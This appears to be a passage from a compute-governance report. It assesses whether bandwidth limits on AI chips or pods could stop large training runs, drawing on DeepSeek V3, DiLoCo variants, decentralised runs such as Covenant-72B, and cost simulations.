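DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter model V3 on 2,048 H800s. Each GPU could send about 200 GB/s over NVLink to the others in its eight-GPU server, and 50 GB/s through a network card to other servers. As Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026), the H800's reduced NVLink speed led DeepSeek to avoid tensor parallelism and to limit how many servers each token could visit. V3 sends each token to eight of 256 specialised experts, on at most four servers. One copy of the token crossed the network between servers to reach each one, and NVLink distributed it from there.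 DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each GPU's 132 processing blocks for communication, so that data could move while the others computed.

These measures worked well. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The main training lasted about 54 days, so the chips achieved roughly 35% of their maximum 16-bit speed. Meta achieved 38% to 43% with unrestricted H100s on Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format and the models differ in design. Still, losing more than half the NVLink bandwidth clearly didn't halve DeepSeek's training speed.

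In October 2023 BIS dropped the communication threshold and relied on measures of computing performance, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. At the same time, it asked for ideas about sets of 256 accelerators.

The H800 case suggests that a moderate cap on each chip's speed is a poor limit if the number of peers is left open, because the owner can reorganise the traffic and add more chips. The case is much weaker evidence against the limits in the previous section. Under the BIS example of 1 GB/s for a set of 256 chips, each chip's share of the outside traffic would be about 4 MB/s, more than 12,000 times less than an H800 could send through its network card. Reorganising ordinary training could not come close to making up that difference, so developers would need a different training method.

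### Local steps and outer updates

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is such a method. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without uploading their data. A group in DiLoCo can be a server, a pod or a whole data centre. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every group starts with the same parameters.
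2. Each group trains its own copy on its own data for H steps, using an ordinary optimiser. It sends nothing to the other groups during this time.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones. The result shows how far local training has moved each parameter.
4. The groups average these differences, usually with an all-reduce.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the starting parameters. Every group takes the result as its new starting point.

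If M groups begin at θ and group m ends at θ_m, the averaged difference is

Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)].

Suppose two groups start with a parameter at 1.00, and one finishes at 0.90 and the other at 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08, so averaging the two copies would put the parameter at 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also has momentum, so it moves the parameter further if earlier rounds moved it in the same direction. In the original experiments, this produced much better models than simple averaging.

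However, the copies drift apart between exchanges. After many local steps, the averaged difference no longer matches the update that closely synchronised training would have made. A larger H therefore saves more communication but tends to produce a worse model for the same amount of computing.

The original DiLoCo cuts total traffic by a factor of H but still sends everything at once. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments, exchanges them in turn, and keeps training while the data is in transit. With 4-bit numbers, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, adds a central program that combines updates without waiting for every group, so a broken machine doesn't stop the rest.

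### Average traffic per group

The average rate at which a group must send data is

parameters × bytes per parameter / (steps between exchanges × seconds per step).

For a model with 671 billion parameters, two bytes each, 500 steps between exchanges and 10 seconds per step, this gives

671 × 10^9 × 2 / (500 × 10) ≈ 268 MB/s.

The group must receive data at about the same rate. In a ring of many groups, the sending and receiving rates both nearly double. This run would stay well under the 1 GB/s limit from the BIS example, but it would need about twice Lucid Computing's limit of 125 MB/s and 268 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also used 500 steps in their own DiLoCo test, but with a model about one eightieth the size.

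The time per step depends on the pod. If its chips were twice as fast and processed the same batch, each step would take five seconds and the run would need 536 MB/s. A fixed limit therefore becomes a tighter bottleneck as chips improve, although the owner of the faster pod is never worse off.

The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the resulting model. It would give a tiny traffic figure for a million steps between exchanges, but the copies might by then be too different to combine. Experiments are needed to determine how far traffic can be reduced.

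### Results from Google

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares the newest version with ordinary training on models of up to nine billion parameters. In the newest version, eight groups exchanged each fragment once every 24 steps. The nine-billion-parameter model averaged 68.0% on text tests (67.8% with ordinary training) and 55.3% on vision tests (56.2% with ordinary training). With a smaller model, reducing the exchanged numbers from 16 bits to four raised the prediction error by 0.09%, while reducing them to two bits raised it by 32%.

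One simulation estimated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time while training a five-billion-parameter model across eight data centres, with one-second steps. Ordinary training needed 198 Gbit/s, and Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers needed 0.84 Gbit/s. That is less than 1/200 of the bandwidth, but it is still 105 MB/s, for a model far smaller than those at the current frontier.

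In a real test, the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s (250 to 625 MB/s). *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google's announcement (Douillard, 2026), reports that this was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same links. The technical paper calls the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a conventional run would have bought more bandwidth. The run was also about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same place, which is a more useful result for judging a limit.

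These experiments support the method with 24 steps between exchanges, but not with 500. Training a 671-billion-parameter model with ten-second steps and exchanging 4-bit numbers every 24 steps would need about 1.4 GB/s, slightly more than even the BIS example allows.

### Runs over the internet

Other developers have trained models over ordinary internet connections:

| Run | Parameters | Participants | Connections | Reported efficiency |
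|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each | Internet | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at a time, with at least eight B200s each | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 Mbit/s up | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 over the whole run, mostly with consumer GPUs | Internet | 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as an H100 cluster |

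The last column mixes two measures. The first two figures count only the time chips spend waiting for data and leave out any loss of quality from synchronising less often. The third compares training speed with that of a conventional cluster.

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers. Participants computed for about 38 minutes, then exchanged updates for about eight. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) exchanged updates more often, every 30 steps, but made them much smaller. From every block of 4,096 parameter changes, each participant sent only the 64 largest. Each change took two bits for its value and 12 for its position. The participant saved the unsent remainder and added it to the next update, a technique called error feedback.

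This comes to about 0.22 bits per parameter, which is 146 times smaller than 32-bit numbers and 73 times smaller than the 16-bit numbers in the formula above. One update for the whole model is about 2 GB. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and a reported 70 seconds of communication, so each participant sent an average of only 1.6 MB/s. But each participant also downloaded every other participant's update, so in a full round it received about 30 MB/s.

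The reported 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with the stated connection speeds. Uploading 2 GB at 110 Mbit/s would take 145 seconds, and downloading 19 such updates at 500 Mbit/s would take ten minutes. Some connections were probably faster than stated, so the run is better evidence for the compression than for the 94.5% figure.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for Llama 2. Llama 2 trained on different text, and nearly twice as much of it, so the scores don't isolate the effect of slow links.

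Pluralis-8B divided the model among participants instead of giving each a full copy. Avraham and colleagues split it into seven pipeline stages and compressed the activations passed between stages about a hundredfold. Participants holding the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their parameters. The run processed 500 billion tokens in 40 days, during which participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. Because no participant needs memory for the whole model, a cap on memory per pod would restrict this kind of training less than it restricts DiLoCo.

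### The loss from adding groups

Adding groups reduces training efficiency more than waiting longer between exchanges does, at least in the published experiments. According to Epoch AI, a 2025 scaling-law study by Charles and colleagues found that going from one group to eight was equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a centralised run. The same study found that the losses shrink as models grow, which would weaken a limit aimed at the largest ones.

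Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built these results into a simulator. It multiplies the computing that the chips perform by several efficiency factors, each between zero and one. For the effect of H local steps, the factor is

1 − α × log10(H),

where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. Fifty local steps therefore cost about 9% of the computing. Compression like Covenant-72B's costs 1%. The factor for averaging many separately trained copies is usually the most important, and ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15. If groups pass activations to one another, the simulator adds a further loss for compressing them.

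Rahman then looked for the cheapest hardware that could match a centralised run of 10^25 operations within about two years. Rahman limited each group to the computing power of 16 H100s, the registration threshold in the draft treaty described earlier.

| Bandwidth per group | In bytes | Cost of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 125 MB/s | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mbit/s | 37.5 MB/s | $18.6 million |
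| 100 Mbit/s | 12.5 MB/s | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mbit/s | 3.75 MB/s | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 1.25 MB/s | $2.79 billion |

Rahman estimates that training at 100 Mbit/s costs about three times as much as centralised training. By that measure, Lucid Computing's limit of 125 MB/s would add only about a quarter to the cost of a run this size. A limit near 1 MB/s appears to make such a run prohibitively expensive.

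The last row needs caution, though. Costs rise about fourfold as bandwidth falls from 100 to 30 Mbit/s, then 24-fold from 30 to 10. The simulator's own formula implies that exchanging updates a third as often would lower efficiency by only two or three percentage points, so the jump may come from the range of arrangements the simulator considered rather than from a physical barrier. The row also describes more than 3,000 groups, whereas the experiments behind the efficiency factors used at most 16 groups and 16 billion parameters. Rahman acknowledges extrapolating by up to 250 times in the number of groups.

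The small groups distort the results in the other direction. They have too little memory for a very large model, so the cheapest run at 100 Mbit/s trains a smaller one on about seven times the ideal amount of text. Rahman estimates that this model would only be as good as one trained on the ideal amount of text with 6.4 × 10^24 operations. A pod of 72 Blackwell GPUs has about eleven times the computing power of one of these groups and several times the memory. Someone with such pods would need fewer copies and could train larger models, so costs could be lower than in the table.

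### How far internet training could grow

The runs in the first table are small by frontier standards. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the 10^25 in Rahman's example. In December 2025, before that run was complete, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised runs used about a thousandth of the computing that went into the largest frontier models. The computing used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

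Epoch AI doubts that the growth can last that long, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. It expects bandwidth to be a smaller obstacle. It compares the networks they could build with Folding@home, a volunteer project for simulating proteins, and with the Bitcoin network. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, and one with as much invested in hardware as Bitcoin could perform about 3 × 10^27. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that today's networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but it doesn't expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

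That forecast doesn't carry over to an owner with thousands of capped pods. Such an owner already has the chips, so bandwidth would be the main constraint, and it could be tighter than on the internet. Epoch AI takes 60 Mbit/s (7.5 MB/s) as a typical household upload speed. A pod of 72 GPUs limited to 1 MB/s would have a slower connection than many homes, and none of the published runs above had such a limit.

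### Reinforcement learning and LoRA

All these runs are pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Pods that only generate attempts don't need to exchange gradients.

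INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised run of this kind as of December 2025, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 800 machines. According to Epoch AI, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model. In runs like this, the attempts can come from a version two to five updates old, so the generating machines can keep working while a new version arrives.

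The attempts are text, so sending them takes no more bandwidth than serving customers does. The bottleneck is sending the updated parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB, which would take nearly 18 hours to send over a 1 MB/s link. A 671-billion-parameter model would take 15.5 days, the same time calculated earlier for its gradients. A strict limit would therefore slow reinforcement learning across pods if it updated the whole model, even though reinforcement learning needs less communication than pretraining. At 1 GB/s, sending the larger model would take 22 minutes, which might be acceptable.

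LoRA removes most of this bottleneck. Suppose one of the model's matrices is 8,192 × 8,192, with about 67 million parameters. LoRA leaves it unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, one 8,192 × 16 and the other 16 × 8,192. Together, the thin matrices have about 262,000 parameters, 0.4% as many as the original. Pods that already hold the model exchange only the thin matrices, so even a 1 MB/s link can be enough.

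The two techniques can be used together, which leaves a serious gap in any limit based on bandwidth. The gap matters most when an owner already has a capable model, because LoRA usually adapts an existing model rather than building one from scratch. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether reinforcement learning could produce large gains in ability under a limit and whether LoRA could work for pretraining. An agreement can't rely on a bandwidth limit alone to stop further improvement of existing models, though the limit has a better chance of stopping the pretraining of larger ones.

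### Is cluster size the wrong thing to limit?

The case against the limit is that training no longer requires a large, tightly connected cluster. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says that large companies could instead combine distant data centres, and communities could train models over the internet. A threshold can also become outdated quickly. The draft treaty that MIRI examines treated chips as networked if their connection was faster than 25 Gbit/s, which was slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any home connection. Google's 12-billion-parameter training run used at most a fifth of that bandwidth.

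Ramiah and colleagues doubt such limits because some methods need only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, according to Ansari. Rahman concludes that governments should track chips, require registration of smaller clusters, limit the memory of unregistered ones, and encourage whistleblowers, none of which depends on how the chips communicate. Rahman also considers bandwidth caps unworkable because internet connections are cheap and too numerous to audit. That problem doesn't apply to a limit inside the chip or at an inspected pod's only exit.

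The argument for keeping the limit is that a strict limit would still work even if developers cut communication a hundredfold. The table below applies published settings to the 671-billion-parameter model with ten-second steps. It shows how many times longer training would take if the pod's outgoing link were the only bottleneck. The last row combines two results that no published run has combined.

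| Method | Outgoing traffic | 1 GB/s limit | 125 MB/s | 1 MB/s | 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 24 steps, 4-bit | 1.4 GB/s | 1.4 times | 11 | 1,400 | 11,000 |
| DiLoCo, 500 steps, 16-bit | 268 MB/s | No delay | 2.1 | 268 | 2,100 |
| Covenant-72B's settings, 30 steps | 61 MB/s | No delay | No delay | 61 | 490 |
| Covenant-72B's compression, 500 steps | 3.7 MB/s | No delay | No delay | 3.7 | 29 |

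The delays are in addition to any loss of quality. They could be longer if the limit applied to incoming data, because in Covenant-72B's design each pod downloads the updates of all the others. With 20 pods and 30 local steps, each pod would download about 1.2 GB/s.

These figures can be used to check Scher and Thiergart's 2024 assumption that exchanges could become 100 times less frequent and 100 times smaller, reducing total communication by a factor of 10,000. Covenant-72B's training reduced it by a factor of about 2,200, with exchanges 30 times less frequent and 73 times smaller. This was about a fifth of the assumed reduction, for a model about a fifth as large as the one they considered, so their assumption was cautious but not extreme.

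A limit of 1 GB/s is therefore too loose to stop low-communication training of a very large model, and it is doubtful that 125 MB/s would stop it. A limit of 1 MB/s would still severely delay training with any method that developers have demonstrated at scale. Even if the combination in the last row worked perfectly, a three-month run would take nearly a year at 1 MB/s. The same run would take more than seven years under Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s, but that limit would also restrict ordinary text service.

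The number of permitted slow connections may matter too. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on training without a central server, found that when bandwidth is scarce, sending fewer parameters to more peers produces better models than the reverse. A Fixed Set that slows outside connections but doesn't limit their number would allow a chip to send fewer parameters to many peers. Capping the number of outside peers as well would interfere with this, but a chip can't enforce the cap on traffic if only the network card receives the destinations.

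Any of these limits would need a large margin to allow for new methods. Rahman's simulator originally assumed that developers could compress updates 16-fold. After a single training run, Covenant-72B, Rahman raised the figure to 150-fold, nearly ten times the original assumption.
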